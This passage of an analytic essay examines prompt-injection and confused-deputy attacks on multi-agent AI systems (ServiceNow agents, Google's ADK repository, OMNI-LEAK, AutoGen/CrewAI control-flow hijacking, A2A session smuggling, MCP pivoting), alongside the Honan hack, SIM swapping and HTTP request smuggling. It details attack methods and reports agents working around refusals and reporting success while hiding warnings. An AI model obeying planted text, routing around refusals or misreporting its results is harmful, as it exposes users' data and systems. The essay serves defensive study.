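ServiceNow told AppOmni that the behaviour was intended, and updated its documentation to explain the risks. AppOmni doesn't dispute that the cause was configuration. Costello told The Hacker News in November 2025 that the finding was alarming because it "isn't a bug in the AI". ServiceNow's reply is a fair description of its software, but a customer who keeps the default settings is still exposed.

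ServiceNow treated another of AppOmni's findings very differently. According to TechRadar's *ServiceNow patches critical security flaw which could allow user impersonation*, AppOmni reported in October 2025 that someone who wasn't logged in could impersonate a user of ServiceNow's AI platform. ServiceNow rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10 and had updated most of the systems it hosts by the end of that month. The ticket attack required no impersonation, since the administrator really had logged in and started the agent.

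Restricting who may use each agent wouldn't have helped, because the administrator would have been allowed to use both agents. ServiceNow's *Now Assist AI agents release notes* describe access lists that control who can discover and trigger an agent, and the administrator would have been on both agents' lists.

Hardy's case suggests that a program should use its invoker's authority when it acts on the invoker's behalf. Now Assist does roughly this. ServiceNow's *Understand the Now Assist AI agents* explains that tools run as the logged-in user. At Tymshare, the rule would have protected the billing file, because the person who ran the compiler also named the file. At ServiceNow, the administrator ran the agent on instructions written by the ordinary user, so running as the invoker gave the attacker more authority instead of less.

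Capabilities would help here only if the administrator passed on very few of them. An agent that receives a capability for only one ticket can't be used to read another, but if it receives all of the administrator's access, a stranger whose text it reads can get it to use any of that access on their behalf.

AppOmni recommends putting agents with different duties in separate teams, which would have stopped this attack at step 3. It also recommends supervised mode, in which a person approves each use of a powerful tool, and says the attack works only when tools run without such approval. ServiceNow's *Now Assist AI agents reference* lists a setting, off by default, that overrides supervision and makes every tool run automatically. Supervision still relies on the administrator noticing that an update to a ticket has nothing to do with summarising it.

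AppOmni also recommends continuous monitoring and sells a product for it. The company demonstrated that the attack can work but gave no success rate. MIT's AI Agent Index, a catalogue of agent products, lists the finding as risk research rather than an incident.

### Google's ADK repository, 2026

At ServiceNow, the platform brought in the second agent. An attacker could also get one agent to start another by having it post a comment in the public repository for the Python version of Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), a library for building agents. *I'll Just Call You* (Lisichkin, 2026) describes two versions of this attack. It was written for Pillar Security, which, like AppOmni, sells security for AI agents.

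Anyone can propose a change to such a repository by opening a pull request, or report a problem by opening an issue. A triage agent read new pull requests in the ADK repository. Its three tools let it read a request's details, add a label and post a comment. A more privileged agent reviewed code and carried out other instructions. The workflow started this agent only when someone with a trusted role in the project posted a comment that began with a particular mention.

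The triage agent posted its comments through adk-bot, an ordinary user account. Google had made the account a collaborator, which is one of the trusted roles. An attacker could plant text in a pull request that asked the triage agent to post a comment with the right opening. When the comment appeared, the workflow checked that its author had a trusted role and passed the attacker's instructions to the privileged agent.

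Lisichkin tested this in a copy of the setup, not on Google's repository. The triage agent ignored the first attempts because it was instructed to apply the project's contribution guidelines. It complied once Lisichkin presented the comment as a step in applying those guidelines. Another researcher had already got the real triage agent to post attacker-chosen text.

The privileged agent could also run commands on its host machine, because nobody had restricted its built-in tools. An attacker could use the agent to steal the token that gave the workflow access to GitHub. The attacker couldn't push code to the repository with that token, but could alter the record that maintainers use to decide what to accept. In Lisichkin's plan, the attacker would hide malicious code in one pull request, wait for a project member to ask for a review, and then put the planted instructions in a second pull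 request. The hijacked agent would edit the member's comment on the first, post an approving review from GitHub's automation account, and remove the request for human review.

Google declined to pay a reward for the report. Its panel reasoned that a maintainer would still have to merge the malicious code, and that Google doesn't reward software supply-chain attacks that depend on deceiving a person. Google credited Pillar and made changes to harden the repository. Google was right that the maintainer's decision was a real barrier, but the attack was designed to corrupt the evidence for that decision, and a busy maintainer might have trusted an approval that appeared to come from the project's own tools.

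The weekend after this discovery, the project added two workflows with the same weakness. One analysed issues from the public and posted comments through adk-bot. The other wrote code to fix an issue and opened a pull request, but only after a trusted person commented with a command. Text planted in an issue could get the analysing agent to post that command, and adk-bot's role again satisfied the check for a trusted commenter.

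This path gave access to more valuable credentials. A filter was supposed to restrict the fixing agent to two programs for working with code and GitHub. One of them can start other programs, and the filter didn't check files the agent wrote, so an attacker could run arbitrary commands. The workflow's environment contained adk-bot's long-lived access token, a Google API key and a key to a Google Cloud account.

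| Stolen credential | What it allowed | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Workflow's GitHub token (review path) | Edit or delete comments; approve changes as the automation account; change labels; dismiss reviews | Could not push code |
| adk-bot's access token (fix path) | Act on GitHub as a collaborator | No public evidence that it could push code straight to the main branch |
| Google Cloud key (fix path) | Use cloud services including Vertex AI, Google's AI platform | Belonged to a separate project for managing GitHub |

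The fix workflow's settings listed permission to write to the repository, but Lisichkin notes that this permission applied only to a temporary token that the workflow didn't use. Google considered the impact reduced because code had to pass an internal import and review step before it reached the company's codebase. The vulnerable workflows were gone from the repository by July 2, 2026, and Google confirmed the fix on July 21. Google had not decided on a reward for this second report when Pillar published the findings on August 3.

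Pillar calls this the first practical case of one agent exploiting another in a real production system. The weakness was in production, and Lisichkin recorded other people's attempts to inject instructions into the repository's agents. But Pillar bases its claim on two demonstrations and doesn't report that anyone used either path to harm the project.

Lisichkin recommends giving agents their own narrow identities instead of tying them to user accounts with broad privileges. If adk-bot had not been a collaborator, the role check would have rejected its comments on both paths.

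### OMNI-LEAK

Neither AppOmni nor Pillar measured how often its attack succeeds. In *OMNI-LEAK*, Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026) measured how often a similar attack succeeded on a system they built, in which an orchestrator directed two specialists. One turned questions into database queries, and the other sent emails. The database had a public table of employees and a private one containing their Social Security numbers.

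The database specialist could access the private table only when the person using the system had permission to see it. Otherwise, the specialist couldn't even detect that the private data existed. An attacker without permission who talked to the system directly would therefore fail, however persuasive their instructions.

Naik and colleagues instead planted the attacker's instructions in an employee's department field in the public table. A user with permission to see private data then asked a harmless question, such as which department someone worked in. The database specialist read the planted text, retrieved the Social Security numbers and included them in its report, along with an instruction to email them to an outside address. If the orchestrator accepted the report, it told the email specialist to send the numbers.

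The access control worked correctly at every step. It based the specialist's read access on the user's permissions, and the user did have permission. The question about a department needed only the public table, but the specialist could still read everything the user could.

The team tried ten attacks, each in two versions. In one, the attacker knew how the database was laid out and could specify exactly what to retrieve. In the other, the attacker had to describe the data in general terms. The team ran each version with five harmless questions and three database sizes, repeating each combination ten times, for a total of 3,000 runs per model. A run counted as a success only if the correct numbers reached the attacker's address. The results for the medium-sized database, each based on 500 runs, were typical.

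| Model used for all agents | Attacker knows the layout | Attacker doesn't know the layout |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 1 leak in 4 runs | 1 in 7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1 in 17 | 1 in 34 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 in 17 | 1 in 20 |
| o4-mini | None | None |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | None | None |

Hiding the layout helped a little but didn't protect any of the three weaker models. OpenAI's o4-mini leaked once in its 3,000 runs, on the smallest database, and Claude Sonnet 4 never leaked. All five models date from 2025 and companies have since replaced them, so the differences between them are more informative than the rates.

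Claude Sonnet 4's perfect score depended on what the attacker asked for. Naik and colleagues also tested a system with no email specialist, where the planted text asked the database specialist to copy the private data into the public table. When the attacker knew the layout, Claude Sonnet 4 did so in about one run in ten. It had often recognised the email version as suspicious, although the two were worded almost identically. The team guesses that its training had covered phishing attempts involving strange email addresses. A designer who had tested only the email attack would have greatly overestimated the model's resistance.

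A strong orchestrator didn't make up for a weak specialist. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the orchestrator and GPT-4.1 mini as the specialists, the system leaked in between one run in 6 and one run in 16, depending on the test. GPT-4.1 mini had paraphrased the planted instruction in a way that hid its purpose, so the orchestrator had little reason to be suspicious. With the models swapped, the system leaked in at most one run in 84.

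Naik and colleagues warn that even a low leak rate can be dangerous. They estimate that at one leak per 500 questions, a company of 100 people could lose its data within five days. If each person asks one question a day, the chance of at least one leak in that time is about 63%. This assumes that all 100 are allowed to see the private table and that every question makes the specialist read the planted text, so a leak would take longer at most companies. Users might also notice something wrong, because GPT-4.1 answered only about 64% of the harmless questions correctly with an attack in the medium-sized database, compared with 98% without one.

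The experiment tested only access control, with no filters on the messages between agents and no person approving emails. Naik and colleagues recommend adding filters at every step and checking what people can write into the database, but they didn't measure how much either would help.

### What the gates checked

Tymshare's operating system correctly identified the compiler as the program asking to write to the billing file. ServiceNow's platform correctly identified an administrator as the person who had started the agents, and GitHub correctly identified a collaborator as the source of the comment. But none of these systems checked whose intention was behind the request. If Clorox's allegations are true, its login system made the same mistake when it accepted credentials that the help desk had just given to a stranger.

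A gate needs a rule about what a component may do for whom, such as refunding an order only for the customer who placed it. Allowing only actions that the originator of a request could perform alone would be too strict, because the shop's customers can't issue refunds and the refund agent exists to do that for them.

Applying that rule requires knowing whom the component is acting for, which is harder with a language model than it was with Hardy's compiler. The compiler's programmers understood that it wrote statistics and debugging output for separate purposes, so they could attach the right authority to each. An agent reads the administrator's request and the stranger's ticket as a single text, and an ordinary tool call doesn't show which of the two led to it.

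## Information that gains trust when it changes hands

An attacker who cannot give a privileged component orders may still give it false information. The shop's refund agent issues a refund when it concludes that the shop overcharged a customer. If a stranger's claim arrives in a message from the orchestrator, the refund agent has little basis for rejecting it. The message shows who passed the claim on, but not who first made it or whether anyone checked it. Fraudsters exploited the same gap in dealings between companies well before AI agents existed.

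### The takeover of Mat Honan's accounts

On August 3, 2012, attackers took over the online accounts of *Wired* writer Mat Honan because they wanted his three-letter Twitter username. One of them explained the method to Honan, who described it in *How Apple and Amazon Security Flaws Led to My Epic Hacking* (2012). They went from company to company without using malware or guessing passwords, and each company's rules let them get what they needed for the next step.

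| Whose rule | What it allowed | Why it was reasonable | What the attackers gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Anyone starting a password reset saw a partly hidden backup email address | Owners need to know which inbox to check | Honan had an Apple email account |
| Domain registry | Anyone could look up who had registered a website | The public can find out who runs a site | His billing address |
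| Amazon, first call | A caller with the customer's name, email and billing address could add a payment card | A new card is only a way to pay | A card number on the account that the attackers had chosen |
| Amazon, second call | A caller with the name, address and a card number on the account could add an email address | Normally only the customer knows the card number | A password reset, and so the account |
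| Amazon's website | A logged-in customer saw the last four digits of each card | Customers need to tell their cards apart | The last four digits of Honan's real card |
| Apple | A caller with the billing address and those four digits could get a temporary password | Some customers forget their security answers | His Apple account and email |
| Google and Twitter | A password reset went to the email address on file | The owner controls that inbox | His Gmail, then his Twitter account |

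The attackers called Apple at 4:33 p.m. By 5:12 they had erased Honan's phone, tablet and laptop, deleted his Google account and started posting from his Twitter account.

Amazon displayed the four digits because it treated them as harmless, while Apple accepted them as proof of identity. Either policy would have done little damage if both companies had followed it. A similar problem arose within Amazon, whose two telephone rules together let a caller plant a piece of evidence in one call and cite it in the next.

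Apple said its staff had not completely followed its policies, but Wired repeated the trick a few days later. Amazon then stopped accepting such account changes by phone, and Apple suspended password resets by phone.

### What a correct answer proves

The value of a proof of identity depends on how much likelier the real customer is to have it than an impostor. If $E$ is a correct answer, Bayes' rule gives the odds that the caller is genuine:

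$$\frac{P(\text{genuine} \mid E)}{P(\text{impostor} \mid E)} = \frac{P(\text{genuine})}{P(\text{impostor})} \times \frac{P(E \mid \text{genuine})}{P(E \mid \text{impostor})}$$

Suppose one caller in 100 is an impostor and genuine customers always know their four digits. A guess has a one in 10,000 chance of being right, so if every impostor has to guess, only about one in a million callers who answer correctly is an impostor. If one impostor in ten can look the digits up, the figure rises to about one in 1,000. If they all can, it is one in 100, the same as before Apple asked the question.

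Apple asked the same question in all three cases, but how easily an impostor could get the digits varied with Amazon's website and telephone desk. Apple could not have worked out how strong its check was by examining only its own operations.

### SIM swapping

Phone numbers have a similar history. A SIM card identifies a phone to its network, and carriers routinely move a customer's number to a new card when the customer loses a phone. In a SIM swap, an attacker persuades the carrier to move a victim's number to the attacker's card, and then receives the victim's calls and texts, including login codes.

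Lee, Kaiser, Mayer and Narayanan of Princeton University tested how hard it was to get an unauthorized SIM swap in *An Empirical Study of Wireless Carrier Authentication for SIM Swaps* (2020). They opened ten prepaid accounts with each of five American carriers. Research assistants then called to request a swap, pretending to have forgotten details such as the account's PIN. AT&T, T-Mobile and Verizon each approved all ten requests. Callers who failed several questions could usually still succeed by answering one correctly.

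Some of those questions relied on facts that an attacker could create. Some carriers asked about a recent payment, but anyone could buy a refill card, add credit to a stranger's account, and then describe that payment. Others asked for recently dialled numbers, and an attacker could trick the victim into calling a number the attacker knew. As with Honan's Amazon account, the company checked the caller's answers against a record the caller had helped create.

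Websites then treated control of the phone number as proof of identity. The Princeton team examined more than 140 sites that used phones for authentication and found 17 where a SIM swap alone was enough to take over an account. These sites used text messages both to reset forgotten passwords and to send the second login code, so two checks that seemed independent both relied on control of the number. Nine of the 17 companies had not fixed the problem when the paper came out, although the researchers had told them about it.

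A SIM swap can affect people other than the account's owner. In January 2024, a carrier moved the phone number linked to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's X account to an attacker's SIM card. The attacker used the number to reset the account's password, then posted false news under the agency's name that it had approved Bitcoin funds. The price of Bitcoin jumped within minutes.

The US Federal Communications Commission adopted rules against SIM swapping in November 2023. Carriers must authenticate customers securely before moving a number, and can't rely on recent payments or call records to do so. They must also notify customers of requests and let them lock their accounts. The commission later postponed the July 2024 compliance date. SIM-swapping losses reported to the FBI fell from about $73 million in 2022 to $26 million in 2024, but the drop began before the rules could have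 had much effect, and the figures exclude unreported cases.

### A stranger's claim in a colleague's words

Something similar can happen in the customer-service system without any agent disobeying its instructions. A stranger writes in a ticket that the shop's records team has already confirmed a double charge. The ticket reader summarises the complaint accurately but doesn't say that the confirmation is only the customer's claim. The orchestrator now has a report from its own ticket reader that the records team has confirmed the charge, so it may decide not to check with the records agent.

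A filter that looks for planted instructions might find nothing, because the ticket contained only a false statement. The summary left out the statement's provenance, the record of where it came from.

The attacker can also do this more slowly, through the records agent's account notes. If the orchestrator has the agent save a summary of Monday's ticket, the stranger's claim is part of the shop's records by Thursday, when the refund request arrives in a second ticket. The records agent then truthfully reports what the account contains. This resembles the two calls to Amazon.

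If two specialists read the same false web page and both report what it says, the orchestrator may count their reports as independent confirmation, much as the 17 websites counted one phone number twice.

The standards that connect agents to tools don't solve this problem. The most common is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in late 2024 as a uniform way for models to use outside tools and data. *TrustShiftProbe* (2026) notes that the program running the model sees only a tool server's response, not how the server produced it, and by default adds the response to the model's context as trusted input. A server could therefore return harmless responses for a while and malicious ones later. *TrustShiftProbe* proposes a plausible mechanism, based on how models weigh text at different positions, by which the harmless responses that stay in the model's context may build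 up trust that an attacker can use.

### Data and metadata

*Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) divides the information that agents exchange into data and metadata. Data is the content an agent was asked to produce, such as the text of a web page. Metadata is information about how the work is going, including status reports, error messages and progress updates.

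The orchestrator uses metadata to choose its next step. If the file reader reports that a file is in an unfamiliar format, a good orchestrator will try a different agent or tool. A system that couldn't do this would fail at the first obstacle. But metadata and file contents usually both reach the orchestrator as text, so an attacker who controls a file's contents can make them look like an error message about the file.

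Suppose a user asks a system to read a document that came by email. Instead of ordinary text, the document contains a fake error message saying that access has failed and the contents can only be seen by running the file as a program. The file reader, which cannot run programs, reports this error. The orchestrator has been asked for the contents and can call another agent that runs programs, so it has that agent run the file. This starts the attacker's program, though the step looks like a workaround for a technical problem.

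Triedman and colleagues call this control-flow hijacking, where control flow means which agents and tools a task uses, and in what order. They treat it as a confused deputy problem, in which an agent passes the attacker's request to other agents as its own report. They distinguish it from indirect prompt injection. It fits the broad sense of that term, since planted text causes it, but the text targets the coordination between agents and reads like a routine update on the task.

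### The 2025 hijacking experiment

Triedman and colleagues tested the attack on three open-source multi-agent frameworks: AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT. They tried three of AutoGen's methods for coordinating agents. Magentic-One has an orchestrator that keeps a written record of the task's progress, Selector's orchestrator keeps no such record, and Round-Robin gives the agents turns in a fixed order. The agents ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro or Gemini 1.5 Flash, but CrewAI worked only with the two OpenAI models.

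In the main test, the user asked the system to look at a web page. The page led it to download a file, and the attack succeeded if the system then tried to run a short program that would have given the attacker remote control of the computer. The team tested two wordings of the user's request with three styles of fake error, running each combination ten times, for a total of 60 trials per pairing of a model with a coordination method. For comparison, the team tried three injection templates from earlier research and asked the systems directly to run malicious code.

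| System | Web hijacking attack | Earlier injection templates | Direct request |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, Magentic-One | 58% | 0% | 26% |
| AutoGen, Selector | 64% | Not reported | 1% |
| AutoGen, Round-Robin | 58% | 1% | 6% |
| CrewAI | 53% | 0% | 0% |
| MetaGPT | 45% | 0% | 50% |

These are the paper's averages across models. Simple averages of its results for each model are somewhat higher for every system except CrewAI, reaching 77% for Round-Robin, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain. The discrepancy is far too small to explain the gap between the hijacking attack and the earlier templates.

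The contrast was clearest with GPT-4o, which refused 72% of direct requests to run malicious code and never ran it. When the same model powered a system under the web attack, the code ran in 58% to 90% of trials, depending on the system. The model's refusals of obviously harmful requests gave almost no indication of how the system would behave. Gemini models accounted for 61 of the 67 cases in which a direct request worked.

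The near-zero results for ordinary injection are harder to generalise from because they come from three existing templates. A template written specifically for one of these systems might have done better. Unlike those templates, Triedman and colleagues' own attack was written with multi-agent systems in mind.

The name "control-flow hijacking" also doesn't fully fit the Round-Robin result. That system fixed the order of the agents in advance, so a false error couldn't bring in an agent that would otherwise have stayed out. Yet the attack worked about as often as with Magentic-One. The fake message must also have affected what an agent did on its turn, so fixing the order is not enough to stop the attack if one agent can run code that another has read.

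The attack's success rate depended heavily on how it arrived. When the malicious file was already on the computer, the attack succeeded in 58% to 77% of trials on AutoGen and CrewAI, but only 3% on MetaGPT. A page containing both the fake message and the program succeeded in about 20% of trials on AutoGen, the only framework tested this way. A picture of the page with no readable text still succeeded in about 30% of trials.

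#### Refusals that didn't stop the system

In several logged cases, an agent recognised the danger but the code ran anyway. In one CrewAI run, an agent reasoned that executing the file could be a security risk and decided to read it safely instead. It made up a harmless file, read that, and noticed that the result wasn't what the user had asked for. The system then went back to the original file and ran the malicious program.

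In an AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write anything malicious. The agent that reads files then wrote a malicious program, with a comment warning that it was a dangerous example and nobody should execute it, and a third agent executed it. In several CrewAI runs, the coding agent put warnings next to the harmful code but reported to the orchestrator only that it had succeeded, and the orchestrator told it to run the code.

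In the last of these cases, information lost trustworthiness in the handoff rather than gaining it. The warning stayed in the data, and the orchestrator acted on a status report that all was well. The other cases show that an orchestrator may treat a refusal as an obstacle to work around. Triedman and colleagues describe these runs as examples and don't report how often such runs occur.

One system ran one of the attack files even though the user hadn't asked it to open any of them. It described a harmless file as instructed, then explored the rest of the folder unprompted and found the attack file there.

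#### Better orchestrators and newer models

A more capable orchestrator can make an attack more likely to succeed. Triedman and colleagues also tried a longer attack on CrewAI, in which the system had to assemble a profile of the user from stored personal data, download a program and send the profile to the attacker. When the attack came from a web page, it succeeded 3% of the time with GPT-4o mini running every agent and 18% of the time with GPT-4o replacing it as the orchestrator. The researchers suggest that stronger orchestrators are better at finishing tasks with many steps, including tasks set by an attacker.

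All four models are now obsolete, and some newer ones were much harder to hijack in the OMNI-LEAK tests. Those tests used systems that were built differently, so we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from the models. The results do suggest that a newer model may be better at detecting suspicious actions than untrustworthy reports.

### Trust between peer agents

An agent may also treat the same request differently depending on who sends it. Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Dark Side of LLMs* with 18 models available in July 2025. They built three small applications whose agents could run commands on a computer, and tried to get each model to install malware. In the first, the command came from the user. In the second, it was hidden in a document that the agent retrieved while answering an innocent question. In the third, one agent retrieved the poisoned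 document and passed the command to a second agent, which had no contact with the user or the outside world.

| Where the command came from | Models that ran the malware |
|---|---|
| The user | 17 of 18 (94.4%) |
| A retrieved document | 15 of 18 (83.3%) |
| Another agent | 18 of 18 (100%) |

Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models treat other agents as inherently trustworthy. In their view, developers designed the models' safety mechanisms for conversations with people, so a request from another agent bypasses those mechanisms.

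The results are good evidence that sending a command through another agent offers no protection. They are weaker evidence that models trust agents more than people, because only one of the 18 models resisted the user's command. Only three resisted the document, so the differences between the sources depend on a handful of models. The three applications also differed in design and instructions, so the sender was not the only thing that changed. The percentages count models that could be compromised and don't measure how often an attack on a given model would succeed.

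Still, agents could plausibly be less suspicious of each other. In ordinary use, nearly every message a specialist receives from its orchestrator is a legitimate instruction, and a specialist that kept questioning its instructions would be of little use. But the interface agent in the third application was also honest, and only passed on what it had read.

### Agent session smuggling

Sometimes the other agent is itself malicious, which becomes more likely when companies connect their agents to ones that other organisations run. Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol Google introduced in 2025, lets agents find each other through published descriptions called agent cards and delegate tasks over several rounds of messages. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) notes that A2A's designers focused mainly on coordination rather than safety against adversaries.

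In 2025 Unit 42 demonstrated an attack on the connection between two agents, which it called agent session smuggling. A user talks to a financial assistant, which can buy shares and asks an outside research agent for market news. The research agent belongs to the attacker. Once the financial assistant opens a session with it, the research agent can ask questions or add its own instructions before delivering the news.

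In the first demonstration, the research agent asked apparently harmless questions to get the assistant to reveal its configuration, its tools and its earlier conversations with the user. In the second, it got the assistant to buy shares that the user had not asked for or approved. According to PECB Insights, a user of an ordinary chatbot would not see these exchanges. The user would see the assistant's reply and, in the second case, eventually an unexpected purchase.

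An attacker who plants a document has to anticipate how the agent will react, because they can't change the text once the agent has started reading. A malicious agent can adjust each message to the previous answer, and because the session keeps its history, it can begin with reasonable questions and escalate gradually. This is one reason to expect session smuggling to be harder to stop than a single injection, although Unit 42 showed only that it could work and gave no success rate.

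Checking the research agent's identity would not have helped by itself, since the assistant was talking to the agent it had chosen. Past good behaviour doesn't guarantee that an agent is still trustworthy either. Unit 42 also lists "rug pulls", in which an agent or tool server earns trust through good behaviour and turns malicious after other systems have come to depend on it.

Delegation creates a related problem over longer chains. If $R_i$ is the set of rights that the $i$th agent in a chain receives for a task, a safe chain should satisfy

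$$R_{i+1} \subseteq R_i,$$

so that no agent can pass on a right it did not receive. *AgentRFC* (2026) calls this property monotonicity and found that no agent protocol enforced it. An agent allowed to read one file could tell the next agent that it may read the whole folder, and the protocol would not reject the claim.

Enforcing this rule would not have protected the financial assistant, which already had the right to buy shares and gained no new rights from the research agent. The assistant lacked a reliable way to tell that the idea of buying them came from the research agent and not from the user.

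### Mohiuddin's findings

Syed Anas Mohiuddin, an independent security researcher, argues that this weakness is greatest where two protocols meet. *Protocol Pivoting*, Mohiuddin's May 2026 preprint, describes an attacker who gets in through one protocol and uses the trust between components to reach something available only through another. For instance, text from an MCP tool might influence an agent that then delegates work over A2A, or a malicious agent on A2A might gain access to another agent's MCP tools. Mohiuddin argues that each protocol's security model assumes the protocol operates alone. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026) also lists confusion between protocols as a separate threat.

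*ИИ-агенты научились заражать друг друга командами через доверительные связи MCP* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian-language news report from October, describes a chain in which a planted instruction enters one agent, which passes it on as an ordinary work request. Because the request comes from a trusted internal agent, the receiving component may check it less strictly than a message from outside. If the receiver is an MCP server, it may have passwords and access to internal services. Every component can be doing its normal job throughout.

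*Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* (2026) summarises work by Kim and colleagues on such a chain. An outside agent got an internal MCP tool to perform sensitive operations through the meaning of its messages alone, without violating the protocol or gaining extra privileges.

Mohiuddin's October update gives more concrete evidence, though of a narrower problem. According to *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (Stanciuc, 2026), Mohiuddin reported the same type of flaw to Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, the French government's digital directorate and the Indonesian city of Tangerang, and all five fixed it. The flaw, called server-side request forgery, occurs when a server accepts a web address from an agent and contacts it without checking where it leads. Whoever controls the agent can then make the server send requests to systems inside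 the organisation's network. Those systems may accept the requests because they come from a trusted machine.

Google rated its version of the flaw 8.0 out of 10. At JPMorgan, one of two similar tools checked addresses against an approved list, while the other fetched any address it received. JPMorgan had adapted the software from an Amazon project that never fetched addresses supplied by the caller, so the mistake arose during the adaptation. This fits Mohiuddin's prediction in May that teams with no shared code or owner would make the same error.

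Five fixed flaws make that prediction more credible, but they don't show how common the error is, since Stanciuc doesn't report how many servers Mohiuddin examined. In each, a server trusted an address because an agent supplied it. That is only one step in the longer chain, and none of the flaws involved one agent obeying another. Mohiuddin says five MCP servers for US federal services, including one that handles veterans' claims, still have unresolved findings.

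## Two components that interpret the same message differently

Checking a message protects a system only if the component that acts on the message interprets it the same way the checker did. Suppose a small program enforces the refund agent's $200 limit, and a request arrives for "150,00", the way many Europeans write 150. The program treats the comma as a decimal point, reads 150 and approves the request. The payment system behind it ignores commas, reads 15,000 and pays $15,000. The limit would hold if both programs used the same rule for commas, whichever rule that was.

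More generally, let $f(m)$ be the action that the checking component takes message $m$ to request, $g(m)$ the action that the next component carries out, and $S$ the set of safe actions. The attacker needs a message for which

$$f(m) \in S \quad \text{and} \quad g(m) \notin S.$$

No such message exists if $f$ and $g$ always agree, but designers can rarely ensure that they agree on every message an attacker might write. Designers can instead have the checking component discard the original and write a new message that states its interpretation, such as "15000 cents". The two components then only have to agree on messages that the checking component writes.

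### Where one web request ends

HTTP request smuggling exploits such a disagreement. A large website usually has a front-end server, which receives visitors' requests, and a back-end server, which produces the pages. The front-end sends many visitors' requests to the back-end one after another on a shared connection. In HTTP/1.1, an old but still common version of the web's protocol, no marker separates requests, so each server has to work out where a request ends from the length given inside it. A request can include its length in bytes, carry its contents in chunks that each have their own length, or include no length, which means it has no contents.

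The attacker sends a request whose length the two servers calculate differently, for example by formatting a length header so oddly that only one server recognises it. Suppose the front-end finds a 60-byte body and the back-end finds none. The back-end answers the request and treats the 60 bytes as the start of the next one. When another visitor's request arrives, the back-end appends it to those 60 bytes.

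```
Front-end:  [ attacker's request + 60 bytes ] [ visitor's request ]
Back-end:   [ attacker's request ] [ 60 bytes + visitor's request ]
```

The visitor then receives the response to a request that the attacker began. *The Desync Endgame Begins*, from the web-testing toolmaker PortSwigger, says the servers typically lose track of which response belongs to whom and log people in to strangers' accounts. Attackers can also plant malicious code in the site's cache and steal passwords from everyone who loads it.

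Smuggling also bypasses the front-end's rules about which pages outsiders may request, because the front-end treated the 60 bytes only as the contents of a permitted request. Intruder's *CVE-2026-75922* (2026) describes an example in a small Perl proxy library. The library forwarded a decoded part of a web address without re-encoding it, so text inside the address could end one request and start another. The back-end attributed the extra request to the proxy, which made the proxy a confused deputy.

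### Kettle's 2025 findings

After researchers drew attention to request smuggling in 2019, server makers tightened their software and blocked the known tests for smuggling. In August 2025, James Kettle, PortSwigger's director of research, argued in *HTTP/1.1 must die* that these changes had mostly hidden the problem. He built a tool that looks for the underlying differences in interpretation instead of attempting a complete attack. It sends slightly malformed headers and looks for responses that neither a normal header nor a missing one would produce.

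| Company | What the researchers could do | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare | Take over any of more than 24 million websites | Cloudflare fixed it within hours and paid $7,000 |
| Akamai | Serve their own choice of content on many customers' sites, including a LastPass login address | Akamai took 65 days to fix it fully after Kettle contacted the company; bug hunters collected 74 rewards worth $221,000 |
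| Netlify | Receive a stream of responses meant for visitors to other sites on its network | The attack soon stopped working; Netlify paid nothing |
| GitLab | Obtain a video from someone else's confidential vulnerability report, after 27,000 requests | GitLab paid $7,000 |

Another researcher, Wannes Verwimp, found the Cloudflare flaw by accident while testing one website. The attack redirected people who were trying to visit other sites, including some banks. The servers that interpreted the requests differently were inside Cloudflare. Kettle inferred that Cloudflare sometimes converted requests from the newer HTTP/2 to HTTP/1.1 for internal use and then back. The operators of the affected sites could not have found the flaw by examining their own servers.

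Many of the other findings involved a little-used feature that lets a browser ask for permission before it sends a request's contents. This adds a step to the exchange, and the two servers can disagree about whether that step has happened. The research had earned slightly over $350,000 in rewards when Kettle published it.

### The case for abandoning HTTP/1.1

Each flaw was an error in a particular company's software, but Kettle blames HTTP/1.1 for making such small errors so dangerous. HTTP/2's binary format leaves no ambiguity about the length of each message. Kettle wants website owners to use it between the front-end and the back-end, where different visitors' requests share a connection. Many front-ends accept HTTP/2 from visitors but convert it to HTTP/1.1 for the back-end. This is worse than using HTTP/1.1 throughout, because the conversion adds another message length that may conflict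 with the others.

Front-ends could also reject malformed requests or rewrite them in a standard form. Kettle says companies avoid this for fear of breaking old software. Amazon, for example, knew that its load balancer and Microsoft's web server interpreted some malformed headers differently, but kept the lenient default to support old clients, though customers can choose stricter settings. PortSwigger also suggests not reusing connections to the back-end, which greatly reduces the danger but may slow a site down. PortSwigger considers web firewalls unreliable and has seen some introduce the flaw to sites that didn't have it.

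In 2025 the popular server nginx could not use HTTP/2 to communicate with back-ends, but version 1.29.4 added support for it. According to Help Net Security's *What changed in nginx 1.30.0*, nginx now also keeps HTTP/1.1 connections to back-ends open by default. An operator who upgrades without choosing HTTP/2 may therefore start reusing connections, which smuggling depends on.

HTTP/2 software has serious flaws of its own. The Hacker News' *10-Year-Old NGINX HTTP/2 Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Execute Code on Servers* (2026) reported that a flaw present since 2015 let attackers run code, without logging in, on servers with HTTP/2 switched on. Days earlier, The Hacker News' *Critical Apache HTTP/2 Flaw Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Execute Code Remotely* (2026) had described a similar Apache flaw that Red Hat rated 9.8 out of 10. Each flaw is inside a single program, so neither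 weakens the argument that HTTP/2 stops two servers from disagreeing about length, but switching protocols still exchanges one risk for another. A back-end that accepts HTTP/2 only from its own front-end should be less exposed to such flaws than a server open to the internet.

### Programs divided after they were written

Web servers are built to receive untrusted messages, but the parts of an existing program often aren't. When developers divide such a program into isolated compartments, each part starts receiving messages that may be malicious through interfaces designed for trusted code. *Assessing the Impact of Interface Vulnerabilities in Compartmentalized Software* (Lefeuvre, Bădoiu et al., 2022) measured how often this creates security flaws.

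The tool ConfFuzz imitates a compromised component by altering the data that crosses an interface while a program runs, and it records crashes on the other side. It was tested on 25 popular applications and 36 interfaces in 39 combinations, many of which earlier researchers had proposed as good places to divide the software. ConfFuzz found 629 distinct flaws, and only three combinations had none.

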